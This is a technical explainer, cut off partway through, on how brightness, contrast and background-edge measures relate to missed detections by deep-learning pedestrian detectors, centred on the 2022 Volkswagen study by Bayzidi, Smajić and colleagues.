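# How lighting, contrast and background edges affect camera-based pedestrian detection

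## Pedestrian detectors and the measures of brightness, contrast and edges

Pedestrian detection means finding people in images, usually from a camera on a vehicle. Automated driving depends on it because the software that plans the vehicle's path can brake only for people a sensor has detected. Deep neural networks, which learn many layers of adjustable weights from annotated images, have largely replaced methods that use hand-designed features.

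Pedestrian detectors miss more people who are far away or half hidden behind a parked car. Part of the remaining difference is related to how bright the person is, how much they stand out from the background, and how much edge detail surrounds them. At Volkswagen, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) compared 21 properties, including some of this kind, in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. Smajić's master's thesis from the same project, *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (2022), describes the work at greater length.

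To measure how lighting, contrast or background edges affect detection, a study relates whether the detector found a given person to a number describing the pixels on and around that person. Both detection and the pixel measure have several competing definitions, and some differ enough to change what a result means.

### Boxes and confidence scores

A detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles called bounding boxes. Each box has the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is the network's estimate of how likely the box is to contain a person, but boxes with a score of 0.8 do not necessarily contain a person 80% of the time.

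Networks tend to propose several overlapping boxes for one person. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes boxes that overlap it heavily. The confidence threshold then removes every remaining box that scores below it.

Researchers set that threshold very differently. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) kept every box scoring above 0.01 and then measured performance over a range of stricter thresholds. Smajić fixed one threshold per network by trying values in steps of 0.05 on separate validation images and choosing the one with the best F1 score, a measure explained below. On KI-A, a synthetic street-scene dataset from the German project KI Absicherung, this gave 0.80 for the network Faster R-CNN and 0.25 for SSD300, a smaller and faster one. The choice can determine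 whether a person who is hard to see counts as detected. For example, a person in deep shade whose box scores 0.6 counts as found at a threshold of 0.5 but as missed at 0.8.

### Matching a box to an annotation

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with annotated ones, which come from human annotators or, for synthetic images, from the simulation. Two boxes almost never agree to the pixel, so the comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

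IoU = area that both boxes share / area that the two boxes cover together

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and one sits 10 pixels to the side of the other, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. A sideways shift of 20 pixels lowers the IoU to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33.

The usual rule requires an IoU above 0.5. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tests detectors across groups of people, follows this rule. Smajić requires only 0.25, arguing that a network has to guess the full body of a half-hidden person and that finding the person matters more than placing the box exactly. The 20-pixel shift would pass under his rule but fail under the usual one.

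When a detector draws several boxes around one person, only one can count as correct. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of detection across body poses and degrees of occlusion, goes through the boxes from the highest score to the lowest, matches each to the annotation it overlaps most, and treats further boxes on the same person as errors. Smajić instead keeps the box with the highest IoU. The person counts as found under either rule, so the difference should rarely affect recall.

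A true positive (TP) is a detector's box that matches an annotated pedestrian. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a box that matches no annotation, and a false negative (FN) is an annotated pedestrian that no box matches.

### Recall, miss rate, precision and F1

The standard ratios follow from these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- Miss rate = 1 − recall = FN / (TP + FN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
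- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set holds 100 annotated pedestrians and the detector returns 85 boxes, 80 of which match. Recall is 0.80, the miss rate is 0.20, precision is 80/85, or 0.94, and F1 is 0.86. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision.

Benchmarks often report a summary over many thresholds, the log-average miss rate. For each threshold one records the miss rate and the number of false positives per image. One then reads off the miss rates m₁ to m₉ at nine points between 0.01 and 1 false positive per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and takes their geometric mean:

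Log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

This suits a ranking of networks. Smajić argues against it for safety work, because a vehicle on the road runs with a single threshold.

Recall also depends on which annotated pedestrians a study counts, so the same recall in two studies may describe quite different groups of people. Li and colleagues keep people who are at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, which is close to the field's "reasonable" subset. Smajić keeps people within 50 metres of the camera and excludes anyone whose box overlaps heavily with that of a nearer person. Feifel and colleagues object to the reasonable subset because it selects people only by box height and visible fraction, which can leave out a person directly in front of the vehicle. They use image segmentation, a pixel-by-pixel labelling of the scene, to separate clearly visible people from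 occluded ones. They then put clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall in a separate category. That height corresponds to a distance of roughly 22 metres, their estimate of the emergency braking distance at 30 km/h.

### Why a property of one pedestrian allows only recall

To relate detection to brightness, one can sort the annotated pedestrians from dark to bright, divide the list into intervals and compute recall in each. Recall requires only true positives and false negatives, which both involve an annotated pedestrian. Precision, and therefore F1, also requires the number of false positives in each interval. A false positive, such as a lamp post detected as a pedestrian, has no annotated pedestrian whose brightness could assign it to an interval. Bayzidi and colleagues therefore use only recall for properties of a single pedestrian. For properties of a whole image they also report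 F1, since every false positive belongs to an image.

Measuring the grey values inside the false alarm's own box would give an average brightness, but not the outline of a person that several of the measures below need. Some false alarms do lie close to a real pedestrian. Feifel and colleagues separate boxes of the wrong size and boxes slightly out of place from what they call ghost detections, the only false alarms unrelated to any person. Even so, they do not split false alarms among groups of pedestrians. They compute a miss rate for each group and choose the thresholds by the false-alarm rate over the entire dataset, so the same thresholds apply to every group.

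Li and colleagues label only some of the people in their images, so a correct box on an unlabelled person would look like a false alarm.

Recall does not measure false alarms. A network that reports people too readily in bright regions would have high recall for bright pedestrians, and a plot of recall against brightness would not show its false alarms there.

### Brightness and contrast

All the measures start from a greyscale image, in which each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The simplest is the mean:

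Brightness = mean grey value of the image / 255

Foreground brightness = mean grey value of the pedestrian's region / 255

The two Volkswagen works average over different regions. Bayzidi and colleagues use the whole bounding box, while Smajić uses only the pixels inside the pedestrian's mask, an annotation that marks which pixels belong to the body. A box around a standing person also contains a good deal of wall, road or parked car, so the whole-box average partly measures the surroundings.

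Contrast has many definitions in vision science. The one most common in this literature is RMS contrast, the standard deviation of the grey values:

RMS contrast = √[mean of (grey value − mean grey value)²]

The region also differs for contrast. Smajić computes it over the entire image, whereas Bayzidi and colleagues describe it as the contrast of the image but apply their formula to the pedestrian's bounding box. Both divide the standard deviation of the grey levels by a constant, which is 73.9 for Smajić and 128 for Bayzidi and colleagues. The value 73.9 is the standard deviation of an image in which every grey level occurs equally often, not the maximum, as Smajić calls it. An image that is half black and half white reaches 127.5. Real street scenes can also exceed 73.9. Li and colleagues use the undivided standard deviation for whole images, and their images range from 11.42 to 89.45.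 Dividing the highest of these values by 73.9 gives 1.21, although Smajić's measure is meant to have a maximum of 1.

Bayzidi and colleagues added a measure that they call contrast to background:

Contrast to background = |RMS contrast of the pedestrian − RMS contrast of the background|, with both terms scaled as above

The formula was meant for a person seen against a low sun, whose body turns into a flat shape while the scene behind keeps a wide range of tones, and it works in that case. It does not measure how much lighter or darker the person is than the background, though most readers would expect that from its name. Weber contrast, an older measure from vision research, does measure this. It is the difference between the object and background values, divided by the background value.

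### Edges and entropy

An edge is a place where the grey value changes sharply over a few pixels. The Sobel filter estimates that change by sliding a three-by-three grid of weights over the image. For change from left to right the grid is:

```
-1   0  +1
-2   0  +2
-1   0  +1
```

At each position the filter multiplies the nine grey values by the nine weights and adds up the results, which gives dx. The same grid turned by 90 degrees gives dy, the change from top to bottom. Because each response draws on three rows or columns, the filter smooths as it differentiates and, according to the documentation of OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, resists noise better for it. The two directions combine into a magnitude at each pixel:

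M = √(dx² + dy²)

Edge strength = mean of M over the image / 255

Bayzidi and colleagues derived two further measures from the same magnitudes. Boundary edge strength is the mean of M, again divided by 255, in a thin band along the pedestrian's outline. Its purpose is to flag people who blend into what is behind them, such as someone in a black jacket before a dark building. To build the band, a program dilates the mask, which makes the silhouette slightly larger, and erodes it, which makes the silhouette slightly smaller:

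Band = dilated mask − eroded mask

Smajić dilates and erodes with a two-by-two grid, so the band is at most a couple of pixels wide and the measure is sensitive to annotation quality. If a hand-drawn outline is a few pixels off, the band misses the person's true edge and the value drops, even though the person is just as visible. This should be less of a problem for masks from a simulation than for masks of real photographs.

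Background edge strength is the mean of M over the surroundings, divided by 255. Bayzidi and colleagues remove the pedestrian and average over "the remaining area" without saying how far it extends. Smajić defines the surroundings as the part of the bounding box outside the dilated mask. The measure was intended to identify busy backgrounds that might distract a network, but the study found low recall against very smooth ones.

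Both works also compute the Shannon entropy of the bounding box, which describes how widely its grey values spread over the available levels:

H = −Σ P(k) × log₂ P(k), summed over the grey levels k from 0 to 255

P(k) is the share of pixels with grey level k, and levels that do not occur add nothing to the entropy. A uniform grey box has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8 bits. Smajić reads high entropy as a sign of texture and clear outlines, but H does not depend on where the pixels lie. Shuffling all the pixels of a box until no person was recognisable would leave H unchanged.

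Brightness and edge strength, as defined here, describe a whole image, and so does RMS contrast in the thesis. Foreground brightness, contrast to background, boundary and background edge strength and entropy describe one pedestrian. A whole-image value can describe an individual pedestrian poorly. In CityPersons, a dataset of real daytime city scenes, images are 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. A box of 40 by 100 pixels takes up about 0.2% of such an image, so the person in it barely affects the average. Bayzidi and colleagues also point out that one street may have strong contrast in the sun and weak contrast in the shade. The brightness variable of Li and colleagues is coarser still because it only labels day or night.

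### One pedestrian in front of two walls

For example, a pedestrian with a uniform grey value of 200 might fill half of the bounding box and stand first in front of a uniform wall with a grey value of 60, then in front of one with a value of 190. The mean brightness over the body is 200/255, or 0.78, in both cases.

At a straight vertical outline, the left column of the Sobel grid lies on the wall and the right column on the person. The absolute weights in each of these columns add up to 4, so the horizontal response is 4 × (200 − 60) = 560 against the dark wall and 4 × (200 − 190) = 40 against the light one. Brightness doesn't change from top to bottom, so dy is zero and M equals the horizontal response. The outline is fourteen times weaker against the light wall, even though the person is equally bright in both cases. A detector that misses this person against the light wall therefore doesn't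 necessarily have trouble with brightness itself.

| Measure | Wall of 60 | Wall of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground brightness, body only | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Foreground brightness, whole box | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| RMS contrast of the box, divided by 128 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Contrast to background | 0 | 0 |
| Weber contrast, from grey values | 2.33 | 0.05 |
| Sobel response at the vertical outline | 560 | 40 |
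| Background edge strength, away from the outline | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of the box | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A person in front of a smooth wall can stand out sharply or be nearly invisible, depending on the wall's tone. Contrast to background is zero in both cases because neither the person nor the wall has any internal variation. Entropy is one bit in both because each box holds two grey values in equal shares. Background edge strength is also the same in both because the wall is smooth.

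The value of 560 is also outside the range of 0 to 255 that Smajić gives for M. Raw Sobel responses can exceed 255, so either his software clipped or rescaled them, or the stated range is wrong. Clipping is plausible because, according to OpenCV's documentation, 8-bit input images can lead to truncated derivatives, and one of its examples stores the results in a 16-bit type to avoid overflow. If responses were clipped at 255, every outline with a step of 64 grey levels or more would get the same value, and the ratio between the two walls would fall from fourteen to about six. Rescaling by a constant would avoid this problem because it preserves the ratios between values.

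The two versions of foreground brightness also differ here. When the wall changes, brightness measured over the body alone stays the same, while brightness measured over the whole box rises from 0.51 to 0.76 as the outline fades. For a light-coloured person, a fall in recall at high "foreground brightness" could therefore come from a pale background and a weak outline, with no change in the person.

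## Why a bright pedestrian or a smooth background might cause a miss

The example of the two walls suggested that a detector might miss a light-coloured person because the body is bright or because its outline is weak. Other causes are possible, since the lens, sensor, image-processing software and network can each lose information before the system produces a confidence score. Engineers have measured many of these steps separately, but applying their measurements to bright pedestrians and smooth backgrounds is mostly inference.

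### Exposure and clipping

During an exposure, each pixel of a sensor collects electrons in proportion to the light that reaches it, and the camera converts the charge into a number. Onzon, Mannan and Heide, in *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, model a sensor with 12-bit values, which run from 0 to 4,095. Leaving out the rounding, their model is:

Pixel value = min[gain × (electrons + noise before amplification) + noise after amplification, 4,095]

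All light above the camera's limit produces the same pixel value, an effect engineers call clipping or saturation. The folds of a white jacket in full sun can therefore become a flat patch, and later processing of that image cannot recover them.

Clipping is hard to avoid because streets have a large dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light. Engineers state it in decibels (dB), with 20 dB for every factor of ten. According to Onzon and colleagues, a typical outdoor scene spans about 120 dB, or a million to one, while a conventional sensor captures only 60 to 70 dB at once, roughly 1,000 to 3,000 to one. Exposure control decides which part of the scene's range falls within the sensor's. A simple rule, which they use as a baseline, aims for a mean pixel value halfway up the scale:

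New exposure = old exposure × (0.5 × 4,095 / mean pixel value)

Suppose a person in a sunlit white jacket stands in a street that is mostly in shade. The jacket has a pixel value of 2,500, and the mean for the whole image is 1,000. The rule roughly doubles the exposure, which would raise the jacket's value to about 5,100, so it clips at 4,095. If the person instead stands in front of sunlit buildings that bring the mean to 3,000, the same rule cuts the exposure by about a third, and the jacket's value falls to 1,700, well within range.

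Such a rule therefore clips bright people mainly in dark surroundings, where their outline is strong. Clipping removes the texture inside the body but leaves the outline, so it should cause a miss only if the detector depends on that texture. The outline disappears only when the wall behind the person is clipped too.

Experiments show that exposure affects detection. Onzon and colleagues simulated a 12-bit camera on 400 pairs of successive street images. They started each pair with a wrong exposure, used a control method to correct it for the second image, and ran a detector on the result. They measured average precision, which combines precision and recall over many confidence thresholds and here runs from 0 to 100. When the control method was a simple rule, average precision for people was 28.9 if the initial exposure was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and 23.8 if it was wrong by a factor of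 ten. With an exposure network trained together with the detector, it was 30.6 and 29.8.

They also tried a method that maximises local changes in grey value, an approach that *Gradient-based Camera Exposure Control for Outdoor Mobile Platforms* (2017) had applied to pedestrian detection. After a tenfold exposure error, it scored only 18.6 for people, so favouring edges was not enough for the exposure control to recover well.

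In a road test with two cameras side by side, average precision for people was 20.2 with the simple rule and 22.5 with the trained network. The route included several tunnels, where the light changes quickly. Neither the simulation nor the road test has separate results for too much and too little light, or for bright and dark pedestrians.

*High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Contreras, Monroy and Bacca, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of clipping. It studies modulo sensors, in which a full pixel resets to zero, so software can reconstruct light beyond the usual limit. The detector YOLOv10 was clearly more accurate on the reconstructed images than on saturated ones. This is evidence that clipping causes missed objects in general, but not specifically missed pedestrians in white clothes.

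### Noise, glare and image processing

In dark regions, the main problem is noise. The number of photons reaching a pixel varies randomly by about the square root of the average. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average therefore varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. If a coat reflects 10% more light than the wall behind it, the difference is obvious at 10,000 electrons, but at 100 it is no larger than the noise in a single pixel. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) warns that noise can dominate a low-light image and make safety systems less effective at night.

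Noise should therefore lower recall for dark pedestrians, but it is a poor explanation for a drop among bright ones. It may contribute to the effect of smooth backgrounds, because noise-reduction software also tends to blur faint textures and outlines.

Glare affects both bright and dark pedestrians. Light from a low sun or a headlight scatters in the lens or windscreen and adds brightness over a large area. The person with a grey value of 200 in front of the wall of 60 has a Michelson contrast (the difference between two values divided by their sum) of 140/260, or 54%. Scattered light worth 100 grey levels would raise the values to 300 and 160 and lower the contrast to 30%. An 8-bit image can't store a value of 300, so the camera might halve the exposure. The values would then be 150 and 80, and the difference at the person's outline would fall from 140 to 70.

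Many vehicle cameras use high-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors, which combine several exposures. Onzon and colleagues note that optical effects such as glare tend to outweigh sensor noise in HDR cameras, whereas the reverse is true of conventional cameras. A better sensor therefore doesn't eliminate glare.

HDR sensors don't always prevent clipping. Onzon, Bömer and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, report that automotive HDR sensors cover a range of about 120 to 140 dB, while a scene that faces the sun past large objects in shadow can span up to 180 dB. They also note that the software that merges the exposures is usually designed to produce a pleasing picture for people and can sacrifice detail and contrast. When they passed the exposures to the network separately and merged them inside it, mean average precision over all object types rose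 by 2.7% compared with conventional merging. A pedestrian might therefore lose texture or outline in processing even if the sensor recorded both. *CD2* (2019), a work on checking processed video for safety hazards, shows a street image in which contrast enhancement left the pedestrians poorly visible.

### Contrast detection probability

Carmakers want to measure such losses without testing every camera with every detector. Experts from the automotive and camera industries took up this problem in IEEE P2020, a working group for a standard on vehicle camera image quality. *Detection Probabilities* (Geese, Seger and Paolillo, 2018) proposed predicting sensor performance from probabilities in safety-critical situations. One resulting measure is contrast detection probability (CDP), which *Contrast detection probability* (Artmann, Geese and Gäde) calls the most important indicator the group was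 working on. Image Engineering, a company that tests cameras, now calls it contrast transfer accuracy. According to the company's *Image Quality Factors*, the same measure applies to lenses, sensors and windscreens, which would help locate the part that loses the contrast.

Klein, Eleftheriou and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of image quality metrics designed for DRI tasks with automotive cameras*, explain how it works. The camera photographs two uniform grey patches with a known contrast. A program then computes the contrast between pairs of pixels, one from each patch, and counts how often the result is close to the true value:

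CDP = P[(1 − δ) × true contrast ≤ measured contrast ≤ (1 + δ) × true contrast]

Here δ is the tolerance, which Klein and colleagues set to 0.1. Suppose that grey values are proportional to light and that noise has a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, which becomes about 2.8 for the difference between two pixels. When the person, whose grey value is 200, stands against the dark wall, the difference is 140, so the allowed error is about 14 levels. That is far more than the noise, and CDP is practically 1. Against the light wall, whose grey value is 190, the difference is 10, so the allowed error is only about 1 level. That is less than the noise, and CDP falls to roughly 0.28.

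To test whether CDP predicts a network's performance, Klein and colleagues, who work for the camera-testing company DXOMARK, simulated an 8-bit camera and a network that reads licence plates. They tested 30 plates at each of 230 combinations of luminance and contrast. For large and medium characters, the correlation between CDP and the share of plates that the network read correctly was above 0.8. It was lower for small characters in noisy images, because CDP is calculated from uniform patches and does not account for an object's size.

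That omission matters for pedestrians because a coat and a wall have the same CDP whether the person stands ten metres away or fifty, provided the light on them is the same. A network can also detect a pedestrian despite a low CDP, because it can combine hundreds of pixels along an outline, which averages out much of the noise.

### How a network responds to brightness and contrast

A network's first layers slide small grids of learned weights over the image, much as the Sobel filter does with fixed weights. If a grid's weights add up to zero, as the Sobel filter's do, adding the same brightness to every pixel doesn't change the response, but doubling every pixel value doubles the response. A grid whose weights don't add up to zero also responds to brightness itself.

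Normalisation, which rescales values before or between layers, can remove some of these differences. Subtracting an image's own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation cancels any uniform change in brightness or contrast, but not a patch of sun that falls on one person. Many detectors instead normalise with constants fixed during training, so even a change across the whole image affects the later layers.

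Some networks learn to compensate for changes in contrast. *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (2018) analysed eight networks and found that invariance to contrast emerged only where several convolutional layers, the sliding grids described above, came before the first max-pooling. Max-pooling keeps the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The last convolutional layer before that pooling was by far the most sensitive to contrast and seemed to stop contrast variation from reaching higher layers. The six detectors in Smajić's thesis all build on ResNet-50, which has only one convolutional layer before its first max-pooling, so they may lack this compensation, though that is an inference from other networks.

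Deep networks can learn to detect low-contrast patterns. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (2019), ResNet-18 learned to find striped patterns in noise. Its contrast sensitivity was on average about 3% below that of an ideal observer, a mathematical detector that makes the best possible use of the image. However, ResNet-18 was trained specifically for this task, and pedestrian detectors are not trained this way on faint patterns.

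Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, tested 45 image encoders without training them for the task. These networks turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and most had learned from large photo collections. The researchers compared the features of a faintly striped patch with those of a uniform field, measuring the difference as the angle between the two lists. In dim light, all the encoders lost sensitivity faster than people do. Cai and colleagues suggest that most training photographs were well exposed and held little information in their dark regions.

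This supports the view that darkness makes outlines harder to detect. It provides little evidence about bright pedestrians, because the average luminance of the patches never exceeded half the simulated display's maximum.

Detectors might miss bright pedestrians because few appear in the training data, just as Cai and colleagues suspect that scarce data affects detection in dark regions. Training reduces the average error over all examples, so a rare appearance has little influence on the weights. In Smajić's histograms, foreground brightness values cluster towards the low end in both KI-A and CityPersons. The only change he describes making to the training images was mirroring some of them, which does not make pedestrians brighter. But the two datasets have similar distributions and recall fell only in KI-A, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the drop, unless the CityPersons test set of 500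 images was too small to show one there.

A detector may also use a pedestrian's surroundings. Each value in the network's deeper layers depends on a large part of the image, so a kerb, a crossing or other people nearby could raise the pedestrian's score. A blank wall behind the pedestrian would provide fewer of these cues.

### Why a smooth background is a puzzle

A smooth background should make detection easier, because nothing near the outline resembles it. People find a pattern harder to see when it overlaps another of similar size and orientation, an effect called contrast masking. Cai and colleagues found that two families of encoders, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, matched human masking data well. The stronger the background pattern, the more contrast the test pattern needed. If pedestrian detectors behave the same way, recall should fall as backgrounds become more cluttered. *Pedestrian Detection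 in Low-Light Conditions* (Ghari, Tourani and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 118 detection methods, also lists cluttered backgrounds and camouflage as difficulties.

Low recall against very smooth backgrounds therefore suggests that smoothness often comes with another problem, possibly blur or fog. Smajić mentions that a low value for background edges may indicate a blurry part of the image. Blur weakens the person's outline as well as the background's texture, and fog does much the same by reducing the contrast of both.

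Darkness also lowers background edge strength, because the measure depends on absolute differences in grey value. If neighbouring bricks in a wall differ in brightness by 10%, they differ by 15 grey levels when the average is 150, but by only 2 when it is 20. The same wall therefore counts as much smoother in shade.

The way Smajić defines the background might also help explain the link between smooth backgrounds and misses. His bounding boxes enclose the full body, including hidden parts, while the masks contain only visible pixels. If a parked car hides someone's legs, the car door lies inside the box but outside the mask, so it counts as background even though it is in front of the person. A smooth door would lower the background edge strength of someone who is hard to detect because they are half hidden.

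If none of these conditions applies, the person may blend in, like the light-coloured pedestrian in front of the light wall. Networks may have particular trouble with such scenes. Cai and colleagues found that their encoders resembled human vision least when a faint pattern appeared on a uniform background. They suspect that such images are rare in nature and therefore in training data. Smooth backgrounds are not rare in Smajić's two datasets, where the values cluster at the low end. A shortage of examples could therefore explain the effect only if the rare case is a faint outline on a smooth background.

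Clutter and these hidden conditions can operate together. Recall would then be highest for moderately textured backgrounds and lower on either side.

### Observations that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of misses, and for each there is an observation that would count against it. All the entries below are inferences from the mechanisms above.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern of misses | Evidence against it |
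|---|---|---|
| Clipped texture | More misses as more of the body reaches the maximum value, often in dark surroundings | A shorter exposure restores the texture but not the detection |
| Weak outline | Dark people missed against dark walls as often as pale people against pale ones | Pale people missed just as often against dark walls |
| Glare | Bright and dark people missed near the sun or a lamp | The same drop with the sun behind the camera |
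| Few bright people in training | Misses wherever training examples are rare | No improvement after adding bright people to the training data |
| Blur, fog or darkness | Smooth backgrounds harmful only in affected images | The same drop in sharp, clear and well-lit images |
| Hidden body parts | Smooth backgrounds harmful only for partly hidden people | The same drop among fully visible people |
| Missing context | People missed on plain backgrounds despite strong outlines | No change in score after adding street scenery around the person |
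| Clutter | More misses as edges near the body increase | No loss of recall when only the background texture increases |

Existing datasets allow some of these comparisons. The simulation behind KI-A records fog, time of day and lens flare, so a researcher can leave out the affected images and measure recall again. Smajić points out that CityPersons has no such annotations, so a researcher would have to estimate fog and glare from the pixels of its real images.

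Clipping is harder to distinguish from a shortage of bright pedestrians in the training data, because both would make the detector miss bright pedestrians. One way to separate them is to record a scene with both a normal and a shorter exposure, or to simulate both. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection Based on a Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) similarly used simulated cameras to test how pixel size and image processing affect car detection.

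The researcher would then darken a copy of the normal exposure until the person is as bright on average as in the shorter exposure. Only the shorter exposure shows the folds of the jacket. If the detector finds the person in both the darkened copy and the shorter exposure, brightness caused the original miss, perhaps because people that bright were rare in the training data. If it finds the person only in the shorter exposure, the missing texture caused the miss.

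## The 2022 Volkswagen study of factors that limit detection

Bayzidi and colleagues wanted to compare many conditions on the same detectors and images, not to separate these causes. Other researchers had studied fog, occlusion, lens flare and similar conditions mostly one at a time. The Volkswagen team presented the results at the British Machine Vision Conference in London in November 2022. Smajić, the paper's second author, completed his thesis on the same experiments a month later, with Bayzidi as his supervisor at Volkswagen. In the thesis, he discusses each factor separately and reaches a different conclusion about bright pedestrians than the paper does.

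Of the 21 factors, 17 came from earlier research. The four new ones were boundary edge strength, background edge strength, contrast to background and crowdedness, which increases the more other people's boxes overlap the person's own. Eight of the 21 are calculated from grey values. The others describe the size and shape of the person's box, the person's distance and visibility, or conditions such as fog, wet roads and the height of the sun. The researchers could study weather and light conditions only on KI-A.

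### Detectors and images

Three of the six detectors (Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and Keypoint R-CNN) work in two stages. They first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its bounding box. Mask R-CNN also marks the person's pixels, and Keypoint R-CNN locates joints such as knees and elbows. The other three (SSD300, RetinaNet and FCOS) predict boxes in a single pass.

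KI-A provided 56,161 images for training, 15,106 for validation and 145,518 for testing. Bayzidi and colleagues report training on a dataset of more than 200,000 samples, which fits the total of 216,785 but not the training images alone. CityPersons has only 5,000 images, and 1,500 of them have no public annotations. Smajić therefore used the 500 official validation images as his test set and split the other 3,000 annotated images into 2,700 for training and 300 for validation.

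All six detectors trained on KI-A for 25 passes through the data. Because 2,700 images are few for a deep network, five of them then continued from those weights for another 50 passes on CityPersons. The sixth, Keypoint R-CNN, did not, because its training requires annotated joints and CityPersons has none. The CityPersons detectors had therefore already learned from simulated people. When a curve differs between the two datasets, both the test images and the networks' weights are different.

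The two datasets also differ in whom they count as a pedestrian. Smajić merged CityPersons' labels for pedestrians, riders, seated people, people in unusual postures and groups into a single "human" class. Recall on CityPersons therefore includes cyclists. A box around a distant group may match several detections because it covers several people.

CityPersons does not record how much of each person is hidden, so Smajić estimated it. He fitted a linear regression to about 3.3 million pedestrians from KI-A, a simulated dataset that includes the true values. The inputs were the area of the full-body box, the number of visible pixels, and the shares of the box's rows and columns that contain no part of the person. On other pedestrians from KI-A, the estimate of the hidden share was off by 0.096 on average. He had no true values for real images, so he left open how well the estimate works on them.

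### Which people the detectors had to find

Smajić scored the detectors with his own measure, the Pedestrian Detection Safety Metric, which counts a miss only if the missed person is relevant to the vehicle's safety. He based the distance limit on the usual urban speed limit of 50 km/h. According to figures he cites from the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland, a car at that speed needs 40 metres to stop under normal braking and 27.5 metres in an emergency. He set the limit at 50 metres to give the vehicle some room to plan.

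The metric also excludes people classed as heavily crowded. If the overlap between two people's boxes covers at least 60% of either box, only the person nearer the camera counts. The reasoning is that the vehicle only has to detect that someone is there, and that the second person will come into view as the vehicle moves. But the rule can also exclude people who are easy to see. When an adult stands just behind a small child, the adult's box may cover the child's entirely, so the adult doesn't count even with head and shoulders in plain view.

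Recall then has a narrower meaning than usual:

Recall = relevant pedestrians found / (relevant pedestrians found + relevant pedestrians missed)

Precision still credits every correct box, including one on a person 60 metres away, so a detector loses nothing by finding people whom the metric ignores. At the confidence threshold chosen for each network, the test results were:

| Detector | Recall, KI-A | Precision, KI-A | Recall, CityPersons | Precision, CityPersons |
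|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.805 | 0.924 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.888 | 0.977 | 0.802 | 0.928 |
| Keypoint R-CNN | 0.888 | 0.978 | – | – |
| FCOS | 0.874 | 0.973 | 0.798 | 0.912 |
| RetinaNet | 0.854 | 0.936 | 0.754 | 0.926 |
| SSD300 | 0.681 | 0.806 | 0.558 | 0.744 |

According to Smajić, requiring an overlap (IoU) of only 0.25 instead of 0.5 made little difference to these results. Training models to predict segmentation masks or body joints as well as bounding boxes also barely helped.

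These averages give context for the drops in recall he reports at particular factor values. He does not say whether the drops are in percentage points or are a percentage of the usual recall. For Mask R-CNN on KI-A, a drop of 30% would leave a recall of 0.59 in the first case and 0.63 in the second, so the ambiguity matters little for the conclusions.

### From a recall curve to a verdict

For each annotated pedestrian, Smajić recorded the value of every factor and whether each network detected the person. The researchers then plotted recall against each factor using local regression, which fits a smooth curve from the data points near each value. For factors that describe a whole image, the thesis plots F1 instead. Each graph also has a histogram of the factor's values in the training images. The researchers judged by eye whether performance fell and whether it fell where training examples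 were scarce.

Bayzidi and colleagues preferred this to a correlation coefficient because the coefficient measures how closely a relationship follows a straight line. If recall were 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 at four evenly spaced values of a factor, the coefficient would be zero, even though the detector missed half the people at both ends. They also calculated coefficients, but accepted boundary edge strength despite its low coefficient because its curve showed a clear effect.

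Both texts use the histogram to define a performance limiting factor. In the paper, such a factor must correlate strongly with performance, and performance must show no visible correlation with how often the factor's values occur in training. Smajić's less strict definition requires only that performance drops at certain values of the factor and that poor coverage in the training data does not directly explain the drop.

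The condition about training data helps engineers decide whether to collect more images. If a detector misses very bright people because its training data contained few of them, engineers can collect more such images. But if it misses people against smooth backgrounds after training on thousands of examples, more images of the same kind will probably not help much.

However, a histogram of one factor can't fully settle this. A training set might contain thousands of people in dark clothes and thousands against smooth backgrounds, but very few in dark clothes against smooth, dark backgrounds. Coverage would look good in both histograms, even though the hardest combination was rare. The CityPersons histogram also describes only the second part of the CityPersons detectors' training, because they were trained on KI-A first.

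Rare values don't always lead to misses. In CityPersons, riders are less common than people on foot, but Smajić found higher recall for riders. When recall does drop at a rare value, the shortage of examples may be responsible, or those people may be hard to detect for another reason.

Neither text sets a minimum size for a drop, and the paper suggests such thresholds as future work. Smajić admits that his definition "still lacks coherence" and calls it a first step.

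### Results for bright pedestrians

On KI-A, recall was more than 30% lower for pedestrians with a foreground brightness of 0.9. On CityPersons, Smajić saw no effect of foreground brightness.

A value of 0.9 corresponds to a mean grey value of about 230. Someone in a white shirt with a grey value of 250 and dark trousers with a value of 60 would average 155, or 0.61, if each covered half the body. Only a person who is pale nearly all over, or in very strong light, would reach 0.9. This fits the histograms, in which most pedestrians in both datasets lie towards the dark end.

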